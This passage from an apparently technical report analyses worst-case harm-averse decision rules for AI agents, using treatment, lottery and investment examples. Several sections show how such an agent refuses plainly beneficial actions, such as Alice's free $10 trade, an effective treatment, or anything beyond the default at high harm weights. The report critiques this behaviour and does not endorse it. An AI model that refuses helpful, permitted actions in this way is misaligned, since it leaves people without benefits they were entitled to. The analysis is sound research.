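Only the upper end of the interval enters λ*, so when the lower bound is positive, the effect of narrowing the interval depends on which end moves. Evidence that raises the lower end does not affect the decision, because the agent was already assuming greater harm.

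A numerical example from Scauda and colleagues shows how much the width can matter. They divide an action's gain by its worst-case harm, which is the formula for λ*, and call the result a priority score. When total harm must stay below a limit, they use the score to decide which patients should change treatment first. The example has two groups of patients and three treatments, numbered 0 to 2. Each row of the table covers a move from patients' current treatment, the default, to the best treatment for their group. The last column is based on the assumption that a patient who does well on one treatment is no less likely than others to do well on another.

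| Patients | Success rate now | Success rate after | Gain | λ* from trials alone | λ* with the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, on treatment 0 | 15% | 65% | 0.50 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Group 1, on treatment 2 | 20% | 65% | 0.45 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Group 2, on treatment 0 | 55% | 95% | 0.40 | 8.0 | 14.5 |
| Group 2, on treatment 1 | 65% | 95% | 0.30 | 6.0 | 9.2 |

With λ = 5 and the trial evidence alone, a worst-case agent would move only the second group, even though the first group stands to gain more on average. Adding the assumption narrows the bound, and the agent would then move everybody. The patients with the largest average gain would also rise from third to second in the agent's ranking.

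### Two outcomes: multiply the successes or divide the failures

When the only outcomes are success and failure, the rule becomes a condition on the success rates p0 under the default and p1 under the action. The upper harm bound is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1, so the agent acts if

p1 − p0 ≥ λ × min(p0, 1 − p1).

A number is at least as large as the smaller of two others if it is at least as large as either one. The condition therefore holds if p1 − p0 ≥ λ × p0 or if p1 − p0 ≥ λ × (1 − p1). The former rearranges to

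p1 ≥ (1 + λ) × p0.

For the latter, p1 − p0 is also the fall in the failure rate, (1 − p0) − (1 − p1), which gives

1 − p1 ≤ (1 − p0) / (1 + λ).

So the action must multiply the success rate by at least 1 + λ or divide the failure rate by at least 1 + λ. Each treatment in the running example multiplies the survival rate by 1.6 and divides the death rate by 2.5. Because either condition is enough, the larger factor determines the threshold, which is again λ* = 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

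The table shows the lowest success rate at which the agent will act:

| Success rate under the default | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The rule is lenient when success is rare, because an action that rescues a few people from near-certain failure has few successes to destroy. It is also fairly lenient, in absolute terms, when failure is rare, and it is strictest in between. For example, if one patient in ten survives a disease without treatment, then at λ = 9 a treatment must save nine in ten before the agent will use it.

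Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, reached the same thresholds from a different starting point. They assign a gain weight to treating a patient whom the treatment saves, a loss weight to treating a patient whom it harms, and a flat cost to every treatment. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall in expected utility relative to treating nobody. If the gain weight is 1, the loss weight is 1 + λ and the cost is zero, treating a patient adds 1 if it saves them, subtracts 1 + λ if it harms them, and adds nothing otherwise. The expected utility is then the harm-penalized objective measured from the default. The value of treating nobody is the same in every compatible model, so minimizing the worst shortfall from it is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case objective.

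Their Corollary 3.2 has two cases. When p0 + p1 is below 1, the policy treats if p1 ≥ (1 + λ) × p0. Otherwise it treats if

p1 ≥ p0 / (1 + λ) + λ / (1 + λ).

Subtracting both sides from 1 turns this into the condition on the failure rate. The corollary needs two cases because p0 is smaller than 1 − p1 exactly when p0 + p1 is below 1. The match no longer holds if treatment has a cost. Ben-Michael and colleagues subtract the cost once. In the harm-penalized objective, a cost to the patient lowers her utility, so it also counts as harm whenever the treatment fails to help her, and λ multiplies it.

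They applied their method to right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure, using records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had it. The procedure was not randomized, so they had to assume that the recorded characteristics account for who received it. The procedure raised 30-day mortality by an estimated 4.5 percentage points on average, although some patients seemed to benefit. Under one set of rules, patients had the procedure only if their predicted chance of surviving two months was below a cutoff. With equal weights, which corresponds to λ = 0, the cutoff was 50% for patients without a do-not-resuscitate order, and patients with such an order never had the procedure. As the loss weight rose towards 2, or λ = 1, the cutoff fell until nobody had the procedure.

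A second set of rules, which used more clinical variables, shows the downside of this caution. The equal-weight rule could harm up to 6% of patients and miss just over 18% whom the procedure would have saved. A rule that treats almost nobody does very little harm, but it could miss up to 25%, and its estimated mortality was higher than the equal-weight rule's.

The rule is most likely to reject small improvements. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which someone must play Russian roulette with either a one-in-six or a one-in-seven chance of dying. If the one-in-six game is the default, switching divides the death rate by 7/6, so λ* is only 1/6 and a worst-case agent with λ = 1 stays with the deadlier game. The worst-case bound only partly explains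 this result. Gelman and Mikhaeil assumed that the two games' outcomes were independent, which raises λ* only to 0.2, and they used weights equivalent to λ = 1. They concluded that such objectives can lead to nonsensical advice.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can describe a sensible choice. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would commit no new crime before trial if released, and 6/7 would commit none if required to post cash bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge might well give more weight to the harm that the state causes by intervening. But the rule is only as reasonable as the default it protects, so the reply is convincing for bail, where release has a claim to be the default, and not for the roulette player, who has no reason to treat the one-in-six game as a baseline.

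### Three ranges of the harm weight

A worst-case agent may refuse an action because it is too harmful in every compatible model or in only some of them. A small lottery, worked out for this report, illustrates the difference. The default yields 0 with probability 1/6 and 5 otherwise, for an average of 4.17. The action yields 3 or 9 with equal probability, for an average of 6, a gain of 1.83 over the default.

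The action does harm only when it pays 3 and the default would have paid 5, a loss of 2. It pays 3 half of the time. In the most harmful compatible model, the default would have paid 5 in all of those cases, so the expected harm is 2 × 1/2 = 1. In the least harmful model, the cases where the default pays nothing all fall among them, which leaves a share of 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 and an expected harm of 0.667. Subtracting λ times the harm from the gain gives the action's advantage over the default:

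| λ | Advantage in the most harmful model | Advantage in the least harmful model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1.17 | −0.17 |

The action beats the default in every compatible model when the harm weight λ is below 1.83/1 = 1.83, and loses in every one when λ is above 1.83/0.667 = 2.75. Between these values, whether it wins depends on the model, and the worst-case agent keeps the default. In general, the boundaries are D/H⁺ and D/H⁻.

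A designer can use this distinction to see what might change the agent's decision. At λ = 2, evidence that the harm is below 0.917 would make the agent act. At λ = 3, no evidence about how the two payoffs are related would change the decision, so the designer would have to change λ or find a better action.

With only two outcomes and a positive gain, the lower harm bound is zero, so the action beats the default in the least harmful model at any λ and there is no upper range. Whenever a worst-case agent turns down an action that raises the success rate, it does so because it doesn't know how much harm the action would cause.

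At the other extreme, an action with no average gain has no middle range, however wide its bound. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe a hypothetical treatment for latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest keep their latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly drug-resistant infection. On a utility scale from 1 to 6, death scores 1, resistant infection 2, latent infection 4 and cure with side effects 5, so treating and not treating both average 3.5.

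Sawant and Stensrud count patients, and find that the antibiotics benefit between half and two thirds of them. Following a rule of switching treatment when at least as many patients benefit as suffer would therefore mean giving the drug. The harm-penalized objective instead uses the size of each loss, which is 2 for a patient who goes from latent to resistant infection. Between a third and a half of patients do, so expected harm lies between 0.667 and 1, the same interval as in the lottery. But here the gain is zero, so any positive λ rules out the antibiotics in every compatible model.

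### Alice's investment, with and without the causal model

The investment example of Richens and colleagues shows how differently two harm-averse agents can behave when only one knows the causal model. If Alice's assistant leaves her investment alone, her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can instead multiply the return by a factor K of up to 20, make a trade that adds $10, or cancel the investment for $80.

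Richens and colleagues compare three assistants. One maximizes expected return and multiplies Alice's investment by 20. If she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

Another assistant is risk-averse and subtracts r times the variance from the expected return. Multiplying the investment by K is then worth 100K − 10,000rK². If 1/(200r) is at most 20, it is the best factor and is worth 1/(4r). The trade is worth 110 − 10,000r, and cancelling is worth 80. As r increases, the assistant chooses a smaller factor, until at r = 0.003125 it cancels the investment. It doesn't make the trade at any r, even though the trade would leave Alice $10 better off whatever happens. The variance penalty counts all the variation in Alice's return, including market movements that would have affected her anyway.

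The third assistant maximizes the harm-penalized objective and knows that the same market movements determine the return whichever action it takes. Multiplying by K harms Alice only if her return would have been negative, and it then costs her K − 1 times the loss. The expected harm is $8.33 × (K − 1). Each extra unit of K adds $100 of expected return and $8.33 of expected harm, so when λ is low the assistant chooses K = 20, with an expected harm of $158. The trade does no harm and is worth $110 at every λ. The assistant chooses the trade once λ exceeds about 11.9, where 2,000 − 158λ falls below 110.

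Now suppose an assistant knows the distribution of returns under each action, as ideal trials would reveal it, but knows nothing about the mechanism. The following results are derived here from the normal formula for the upper harm bound. The trade's worst-case harm is $74.89. If the only alternative is to leave the investment alone, the assistant makes the trade only when λ is below 10/74.89 = 0.134. The twentyfold gamble has a worst-case harm of about $209 and a gain of $1,900, so its threshold λ* is about 9.1.

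| Harm weight | Assistant that knows the model | Worst-case assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9.1 | multiplies by 20 | multiplies by 20 |
| 9.1 to 11.9 | multiplies by 20 | leaves the investment alone |
| Above 11.9 | adds $10 | leaves the investment alone |

The worst-case assistant never makes the trade when the gamble is available. For λ below 0.134 the gamble is far better than the trade, and for λ above 0.134 even doing nothing is better than the trade. At λ = 5, for example, the gamble scores about 955, the default 100 and the trade −264. The penalty is meant to protect Alice, but it makes the assistant turn down a free $10 for her and take a gamble that could lose her thousands.

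Smaller gambles don't offer a compromise. For normal outcomes, λ* depends only on x, the gain divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. Dividing D by the formula for the upper bound gives

λ* = x / (φ(x) − x × Φ(−x)),

where φ and Φ are again the standard normal density and its cumulative distribution function. This rises steeply:

| x | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
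| λ* | 0.13 | 0.87 | 2.5 | 12 | 236 |

For the trade, x = 10/200 = 0.05. For multiplying by K, x = (K − 1)/(K + 1), which grows with K, so the largest gamble has the highest λ* and is the last one the assistant gives up. Until then, the assistant has no reason to choose a smaller factor, because each further unit of K, up to K = 20, adds $100 of expected return and at most about $8.20 to the upper bound.

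### The jump at the default

The assistant has this strange preference because the worst-case objective is discontinuous at the default. If the trade added one cent to Alice's return instead of $10, its worst-case harm under the formula would be just under $80, more than that of the original trade, even though its effect would be almost indistinguishable from leaving the investment alone. An action that produced the same distribution of returns as the default, such as leaving the money alone and sending Alice a thank-you note, would have a worst-case harm of $79.79, although the default itself has none.

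This is because Alice has only one potential outcome under the default, so comparing the default with itself requires no choice of coupling. Under any other action she has a separate potential outcome, and the trials reveal only its distribution. The agent therefore has to allow for a model in which even the one-cent trade reverses her outcome.

The jump also occurs with two outcomes. If a new treatment has the same success rate p as the default, its upper harm bound is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which can be as much as one half.

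In effect, the agent incurs a roughly fixed penalty for doing anything other than the default. In the investment example, the penalty is about $80 times λ. At λ = 1, an alternative with the same spread of returns as Alice's own investment must add at least $55 on average before the assistant will choose it. A modest improvement and a large one incur much the same penalty, so the rule favours the large one. The gamble's gain is 190 times that of the trade, but its upper bound is less than three times as large.

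Among actions other than the default, the objective changes smoothly. Adding $11 scores slightly better than adding $10, as it should. A lottery that mostly selects the default incurs only a small part of the penalty, because its harm is the average of the harms of the actions it might select. A one-in-a-hundred chance of the twentyfold gamble has a worst-case harm of about $2, far below that of the one-cent trade.

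A designer therefore has to define the default carefully. If the description is so narrow that adding a thank-you note makes an action count as different from the default, the agent will treat trivial variations as dangerous and tend to do exactly what the description says.

The jump matters most when the agent chooses an amount. In the aripiprazole model of Richens and colleagues, harm falls to zero as the dose does. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowers the best dose gradually, from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day, and a reduction that gives up only 2% of the treatment effect can remove 90% of the harm. But if a worst-case agent knows only the distribution of symptoms at each dose, its upper bound on harm stays above zero as the dose and the gain approach zero, because patients' symptoms vary even without the drug. The λ* of a tiny dose is therefore close to zero, and the agent prescribes either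 a substantial dose or nothing. To restore the gradual behaviour, the designer must assume a link between each patient's outcome on a small dose and her outcome on none.

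## What the worst-case objective guarantees and where the guarantee stops

The worst-case objective treats small improvements strangely, but it guarantees that whenever the agent prefers an action to the default, the action's expected benefit is at least 1 + λ times its expected harm, whichever compatible model is true. A less cautious rule can't guarantee this on the same evidence. But the guarantee covers only comparisons with the default. When choosing between two other actions, the agent may pick the more harmful one even if it brings no extra benefit.

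### The ratio guarantee and its converse

When Richens and colleagues propose the upper bound, they claim that it is enough to hold the agent to a fixed ratio of benefit to harm. They give no proof, so here is one. Suppose the agent finds action a at least as good as the default, so that W(a) ≥ W(ā). By the break-even rule, the gain D then satisfies

D ≥ λ × H⁺(a).

Take any compatible model M. Expected benefit minus expected harm is D in every model, and harm in M is at most H⁺(a). Therefore

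E[b | a; M] = D + E[h | a; M] ≥ λ × H⁺(a) + E[h | a; M] ≥ (1 + λ) × E[h | a; M].

The true model is one of the compatible models, so the inequality holds there too.

The three versions of treatment 2's table, one for each value of the shift φ, give these ratios:

| Compatible model | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Benefit per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | no limit |
| φ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
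| φ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

At λ = 1.5 the agent is only just willing to treat, and the guaranteed ratio is 2.5 (last row).

The converse also holds. Suppose an action's expected benefit is at least 1 + λ times its expected harm in every compatible model. One of those models is M*, which reverses everybody's rank and gives an expected harm of H⁺(a) and an expected benefit of D + H⁺(a). Then D + H⁺(a) ≥ (1 + λ) × H⁺(a), which simplifies to D ≥ λ × H⁺(a), so the agent rates the action at least as good as the default. The actions that pass the agent's test are therefore exactly the ones for which the trials establish the ratio. A rule that accepted any other action would accept one whose ratio falls short in some model that fits all the trials.

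The converse holds only if the bound is sharp. With a looser upper bound, the agent would still take only actions that meet the ratio, but it would also reject some that meet it in every compatible model.

One practical limit on the guarantee is that the default has to be available. If a doctor must give one of the two treatments, an agent with λ = 2 will pick one of them, even though the trials establish a ratio of only 2.5 and the harm weight requires 3.

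The agent also needs the right interventional distributions. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 relies on the old trial at a new hospital, where only 60% of treated patients survive. It expects a benefit-to-harm ratio of at least 2, but the harm there could be as high as 0.4, with a benefit of 0.5, for a ratio of 1.25. Richens and colleagues warn that harm-averse agents remain vulnerable to misspecified models and unsafe exploration.

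Finally, the guarantee concerns averages. At λ = 1.5, it permits a treatment that kills one patient in five who would otherwise have lived, if it saves half of all patients. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), which derives bounds on the harm an action does through particular causal pathways, recommends using them to support decisions, not as guarantees about individual outcomes.

### Choosing between two actions other than the default

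Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and strictly less expected harm. Such an action is hard to defend at any positive harm weight, since the extra harm achieves nothing. Their Theorem 2 establishes that an agent with the ordinary harm-penalized objective never takes one when λ is positive. If a′ has at least as much utility as a and less harm, then

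E[U | a′] − λ × E[h | a′; M] > E[U | a] − λ × E[h | a; M],

so a cannot be the agent's best option. (The printed proof has plus signs where these minus signs belong, and with plus signs the inequality does not follow.)

The argument fails for the worst-case objective because the less harmful action may have the higher upper bound. We can add a third treatment to the running example. Everyone who takes it survives, but with a lasting disability that lowers their utility from 1 to 0.8. Half of the patients would have recovered fully without treatment, and each of them loses 0.2, so the expected harm is 0.1. The trial data are enough to calculate this figure exactly, because the outcome of treatment 3 is certain and so every coupling gives the same harm.

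| | Expected utility | True harm | Upper harm bound | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2λ |
| Treatment 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

At every positive λ, the agent chooses treatment 3, which it is sure causes harm, over the other treatment, which in fact harms nobody. If it may also leave patients untreated, it gives treatment 3 until λ reaches 3 and treats nobody after that. The ratio guarantee holds throughout, because treatment 3's benefit of 0.4 is four times its harm.

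The agent can even choose an action that is worse on both counts. Suppose the disability lowers utility to 0.75. Treatment 3 then has lower expected utility than treatment 1 and a harm of 0.125. With λ = 1, treatment 3 scores 0.625, treatment 1 scores 0.6, and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent still chooses treatment 3.

On the trial evidence alone, this choice is not foolish, since treatment 1 might have been killing a fifth of its patients. There is also a limit to how much the agent can lose. Write V(a; M) for the harm-penalized objective in model M, and suppose the agent chooses a over a′. Then

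V(a; M) ≥ W(a) ≥ W(a′) ≥ V(a′; M) − λ × (H⁺(a′) − H⁻(a′)).

The first step holds because harm in M is at most the upper bound, and the last step holds because that harm is at least the lower bound. The agent's loss is therefore at most λ times the bound width of the action it passed over. In the original example with λ = 1, this limit is 0.2 and the actual loss is 0.1. If the trials determine that action's harm exactly, the width is zero and the agent loses nothing.

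Part of Theorem 2 also still holds. The worst-case objective is the ordinary objective in the model M*, so the agent never takes an action that is strictly harmful in M*. It therefore never takes an action that is strictly harmful in every compatible model, that is, an action whose harm can be proved pointless from the trials.

A stricter rule, under which the agent chooses an action only if it beats every alternative in every compatible model, would often give no answer. Under the harm-penalized objective, for example, treatment 1 beats treatment 3 by 0.1λ in the model where treatment 1 does the least harm and loses by the same amount in the model where it does the most. Koch and colleagues warn that methods based on bounds may fail to produce a recommendation, and that having more treatments often makes the problem worse. The worst-case objective always produces a ranking because it assigns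 each action a single number.

Another possible repair is to drop the common default and measure each action's harm directly against its rival. Sawant and Stensrud point out that ordering treatments by counterfactual harm in this way can be intransitive. The following case shows how, if harm means the share of patients who lose out. Three groups of equal size have these utilities:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
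|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Switching everybody from A to B makes two thirds of them worse off, as does switching from B to C or from C back to A. Measuring harm against a single default rules out such cycles, but the guarantee then holds only relative to that default.

### Why a better score cannot solve the problem

Other objectives share the worst-case objective's failure with treatment 3. Richens and colleagues prove two theorems about what they call factual objectives, which score each combination of action and outcome and maximize the average score. Expected utility and a reward learned from human feedback are both examples. Both theorems concern shifts in the environment that change how outcomes arise, and both assume that the actions' ranges of utility overlap, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn from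 outcomes.

According to Theorem 3, there is always a shift after which maximizing expected utility is strictly harmful. The proof constructs an environment in which the default and another action have the same expected utility and their outcomes are uncertain and independent. For example, suppose survival on a treatment falls to 50%, the same as without it. A quarter of patients then die on the treatment but would have lived without it, and another quarter are saved. Since both options have the same expected utility, treating everybody is one of the agent's best policies, even though it is strictly harmful.

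A worst-case agent avoids this failure. If an action does any harm in the true model, the upper bound on its harm is positive. The action therefore scores less than the default at any positive λ if its expected utility is no higher than the default's.

Theorem 4 extends the result from expected utility to every factual objective, including the worst-case agent's. In the two-treatment example, suppose clinical reviewers notice that treatment 2 causes allergic deaths, and penalize deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1. The agent learns to give treatment 1, which is the right choice. If the two treatments then swap mechanisms, all the survival rates stay the same, and the agent continues to give treatment 1 although it is now the harmful one. Retraining the agent in the new environment does not change its choice, because the new data match the old.

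The general proof has the same structure. It starts from an environment in which the default and two other actions, a₁ and a₂, all have the same expected utility, and in which a₁ and a₂ do equal and positive harm. A shift like φ then raises the harm of a₁ in one new environment and lowers it in another, without changing any interventional distribution or the harm of a₂. To avoid strict harm, the objective would have to rank a₁ below a₂ in the first environment and above it in the second. But it has the same value in both, so it fails in at least one. If a₁ and a₂ start with unequal harms, the proof mixes the more harmful action with the default in a lottery until the harms match, and then proceeds as before. (Richens and colleagues give the wrong sign for the effect of their shift on harm, which swaps the two environments and leaves the conclusion intact.)

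The proof for factual objectives also covers the worst-case objective, although that objective is not strictly factual. Its upper harm bound is not an average of scores, and it also depends on the distribution of outcomes under the default. But the proof requires only that the objective's value stay the same when all the interventional distributions do. The upper bound meets this requirement because the integral that defines it contains only F0 and Fa. A variance penalty, the midpoint of the two harm bounds, and anything else a designer could calculate from trials also meet it.

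Theorem 4 omits a necessary qualification. Its proof restricts the agent to two options, neither of which is the default. If the default is available, an objective that scores it 1 and everything else 0 is a trivial counterexample. That objective is factual but never strictly harmful, because the default causes zero harm and no action can cause less.

The exception has little practical use. Suppose the agent can give treatment 1, treatment 2 or nothing, and its objective depends only on the trials. If it gives either treatment, that choice is strictly harmful under one of the two sets of mechanisms. It can rule out strict harm only by treating nobody, which lowers survival from 80% to 50%. To do better, it needs information about the causal model that the trials do not provide.

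### How much rests on the default

Since the guarantee is relative to the default, changing the default can reverse the agent's decision. In the running example, the upper bound of 0.2 on either treatment's harm assumes that the default is no treatment. If the default is treatment, the action in question is withholding it, and the upper bound on its harm is min(0.8, 0.5) = 0.5. With λ = 2, the scores are:

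| | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Withhold treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5 |

For any λ above 1.5, the agent withholds the treatment under the first default and gives it under the second. The trials, the patients' utilities and the harm weight are the same in both cases.

The choice of default matters more when the agent lacks information. An agent that knew treatment 1's mechanism would choose it over no treatment under either default, because treatment 1 never harms anyone compared with no treatment. The worst-case agent can't rule out that switching from either option to the other would cause harm, so it favors whichever one the designer named as the default.

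Richens and colleagues show through examples that the choice of default often reflects a duty. Alice does not harm Bob by failing to give him golf clubs as a present, but if she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for them, she harms him by withholding them. Bob goes without the clubs in both cases, but in the second the natural default is that Alice hands them over. Similarly, a negligent doctor harms a patient by not treating him, while a passer-by who does not treat him only fails to benefit him. *Path-specific harm decomposition* also treats the baseline as a normative choice, and recommends involving domain experts, ethics reviewers and the people affected.

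However, duty does not always determine the default. In another example, a doctor follows guidelines that prescribe treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the prescribed treatment were the default, the harm would be zero by definition. Richens and colleagues make no treatment the default instead, because they are asking whether the drug itself hurt the patient.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who proposed a rival definition, objected to assigning zero harm to the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, not a moral judgement. That is a fair reply about measurement, but when an agent maximizes the worst-case objective, the zero counts in favour of choosing the default, however bad it is. Suppose 10% of patients survive without treatment and 85% survive with it. The upper bound on harm from treatment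 is 0.1, so λ* is 7.5, and an agent with λ = 9 leaves everybody untreated. For every 100 patients, 75 more die than would with treatment, yet the harm term is zero. These deaths still lower the expected utility, but without the extra weight that λ gives to harm.

One could avoid naming a default by comparing each action with every alternative and penalizing the largest resulting harm. In the original causal model, 16% of patients die on treatment 1 but would have lived on treatment 2, and another 16% die on treatment 2 but would have lived on treatment 1. Both treatments therefore have a harm of 0.16 under this measure, which removes the distinction between them that motivated the approach. Richens and colleagues reject this kind of measure for medicines because it counts treatment 1 as harmful merely for being less effective than treatment 2 in some patients.

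### Very large harm weights

Raising λ strengthens the guarantee but leaves fewer actions that can meet it. If the agent has finitely many options, some finite λ exceeds the break-even weight of every action with a positive upper bound. Once λ is that large, the agent maximizes expected utility among the actions whose upper bound is zero.

Very few actions qualify, because the upper bound is zero only if the action's worst result is at least as good as the default's best. With survival as the utility, either everybody must die without the treatment or everybody must survive with it. The default itself always qualifies, so in most realistic problems an agent with a very large λ does whatever the default prescribes.

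An agent that knows the causal model can still take any action that does no harm in that model, however large λ is. The worst-case agent gives up some of these actions, including treatment 1 and Alice's $10 trade. A designer who gives the worst-case agent a huge λ to express the rule "first, do no harm" therefore imposes a much stricter rule, forbidding any action that the trials cannot prove harmless.

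### What an outside observer can infer about expected harm

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer can learn by watching a system. It assumes that the system maximizes expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment under observation. The observer sees the decisions and their results but not the model.

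When utility is either 0 or 1, their Theorem 6 bounds the harm the system expects, but the printed bounds are wrong. They run from max(0, p0 + p1 − 1) to min(p0, p1), where p0 is the success rate under the default and p1 is the rate under the action. This is the range for the share of people who do well under both actions. The proof correctly identifies harm as doing well under the default and badly under the action, but then applies the wrong formula. For example, if everybody survives with a treatment and half would have survived without it, the printed bounds put the treatment's harm at exactly 0.5, although nobody dies.

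The correct cell has the same Fréchet bounds as the agent's own problem, with an upper bound of min(p0, 1 − p1). For either treatment in the running example, these bounds are 0 and 0.2, whereas the printed formula gives 0.3 and 0.5. One system might model treatment 2 as harming nobody, while another models it as killing a fifth of all patients, all of whom would otherwise have lived. If both systems maximize expected utility, they act identically, so no amount of observation in that environment can tell them apart.

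A system's behaviour still reveals more about expected harm than about perceived unfairness. Bellot and colleagues treat perceived unfairness as how much the system expects its utility to change if a person had belonged to a different group, such as another gender. Whatever the data, observation leaves a range of width 1 for that change, and the range always includes zero. The corrected range for harm is never wider than 0.5.

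Both results weaken when the system's predictions are only approximately right. If its predicted survival rates could each be off by five percentage points, expected harm in the running example could be as high as min(0.55, 0.25) = 0.25. Asking the system directly may not help, since a language model's answers cannot be assumed to match what it will do, as Bellot and colleagues note.

An observer can learn more from a system that penalizes harm, if its λ is known. Our inference uses the break-even rule. Suppose a system with λ = 2 uses the ordinary harm-penalized objective with its own causal model, and must choose between treatment 2 and doing nothing. The treatment's gain is 0.3, so the system treats if it expects a harm below 0.3/2 = 0.15 and refuses if it expects more. A refusal therefore narrows the possible range of its expected harm from 0–0.2 to 0.15–0.2.

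A worst-case agent's decisions do not depend on which compatible model it considers likely, so an observer cannot infer this from them. This independence also makes the agent easier to audit, because a regulator with the same trial results, utilities, default and λ can recompute every score and check each decision without knowing what the agent believes about any individual patient.

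## Narrowing the bound with covariates, observational data and assumptions

The worst-case agent turns down treatment 1 and Alice's $10 trade because the trial results are consistent with a model in which each does a lot of harm. Any information that rules out the most harmful models lowers the upper harm bound H⁺(a) and so raises the break-even weight λ* = D/H⁺(a). More detailed data can sometimes rule out these models without new assumptions. To lower the bound further, a designer has to assume something about how a person's potential outcomes are related, and trials can often refute such an assumption but almost never confirm it.

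### Bounding harm within groups

Suppose a trial also records a covariate x, a characteristic that each patient has before treatment, such as age or a test result. The trial then gives survival rates p0(x) and p1(x) for each group, and the Fréchet bounds hold within each group. Kallus proved that averaging them over the groups gives sharp bounds for the whole population:

average of max(0, p0(x) − p1(x)) ≤ h ≤ average of min(p0(x), 1 − p1(x)).

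This interval is never wider than the one that ignores x. The smaller of p0(x) and 1 − p1(x) is at most either one, so its average is at most p0 and at most 1 − p1. The new upper bound therefore cannot exceed min(p0, 1 − p1), and the same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the lower bound cannot fall. When utility takes many values, the integral formula replaces the minimum within each group, and the most harmful model reverses people's ranks only within their own group.

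A covariate can also leave the upper bound unchanged. If p0(x) is smaller than 1 − p1(x) in every group, the average is still p0. The bound falls only if p0(x) is smaller in some groups and 1 − p1(x) is smaller in others. Liang and Wu show that sorting people into these two classes is enough to reach the sharp upper bound, and that four classes are enough to reach both the lower and upper sharp bounds.

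Treatment 1 illustrates this. It cures 60% of the patients who would otherwise die. Imagine a blood test that splits patients into two equal halves with different chances of recovering untreated:

| Recover untreated, in each half | Survive with treatment 1 | Upper harm bound in each half | Average bound | λ* for treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 80% and 80% | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
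| 60% and 40% | 84% and 76% | 0.16 and 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 90% and 10% | 96% and 64% | 0.04 and 0.10 | 0.07 | 4.3 |
| 100% and 0% | 100% and 60% | 0 and 0 | 0 | no limit |

A weak test doesn't lower the bound, but a perfect one lowers it to zero, and the agent is then willing to give treatment 1 to everybody at any λ. (For patients who would recover anyway, treating and not treating tie.) The agent doesn't need to test its own patients for this, as long as the trial tested its participants.

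For treatment 2, the useful test is for the allergy. All of the allergic patients, one in five, die on the treatment, and half of them would have lived without it, so harm in this group is exactly 0.5. Everybody else survives treatment, so their harm is zero. Average harm is therefore 0.1, which raises λ* for treating everyone from 1.5 to 3. If the agent can also test its own patients, it treats the 80% who are not allergic and leaves the rest untreated, and survival rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. It chooses this policy at every λ because the policy harms nobody and raises average survival.

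When both drugs are available, a test can change which one the agent prefers. If the agent knows who would recover untreated, it gives treatment 2 to the patients who would otherwise die, even though that drug causes the allergic deaths. Neither drug can harm these patients, and treatment 2 saves 80% of them, while treatment 1 saves 60%. Survival is again 90%. If the agent also knows who is allergic, it can give treatment 1 to allergic patients and treatment 2 to everyone else, and 96% survive at any λ.

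Covariates are the safest way to narrow the bound because they require no assumptions beyond those randomization already justifies. But dividing patients by covariates leaves fewer in each group, so each group's survival rates are less certain.

### Records of what people chose

Hospitals and companies often have records of what happened to people who chose for themselves. Write r1 and d1 for the shares of the population who chose the action and then recovered or died, and r0 and d0 for the same shares among those who chose the default. The bounds of Tian and Pearl, which Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, apply to harm, combine these records with the trial:

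h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1, d1 + r0, p0 − p1 + r1 + d0),

h ≥ max(0, p0 − p1, r0 + r1 − p1, p0 − r0 − r1).

These expressions look arbitrary, but they follow from the covariate bounds once we treat a person's own choice as the covariate, a reading that Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, urge. The trial did not record what its patients would have chosen, but subtraction recovers what is needed. A share p0 of people live under the default. Of these, r0 are people who would choose the default anyway, so p0 − r0 are people who would choose the action. In the same way, p1 − r1 would choose the default but live under the action. The Fréchet bounds for each group are then

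- people who choose the action: harm ≤ min(p0 − r0, d1)
- people who choose the default: harm ≤ min(r0, r0 + d0 − p1 + r1)

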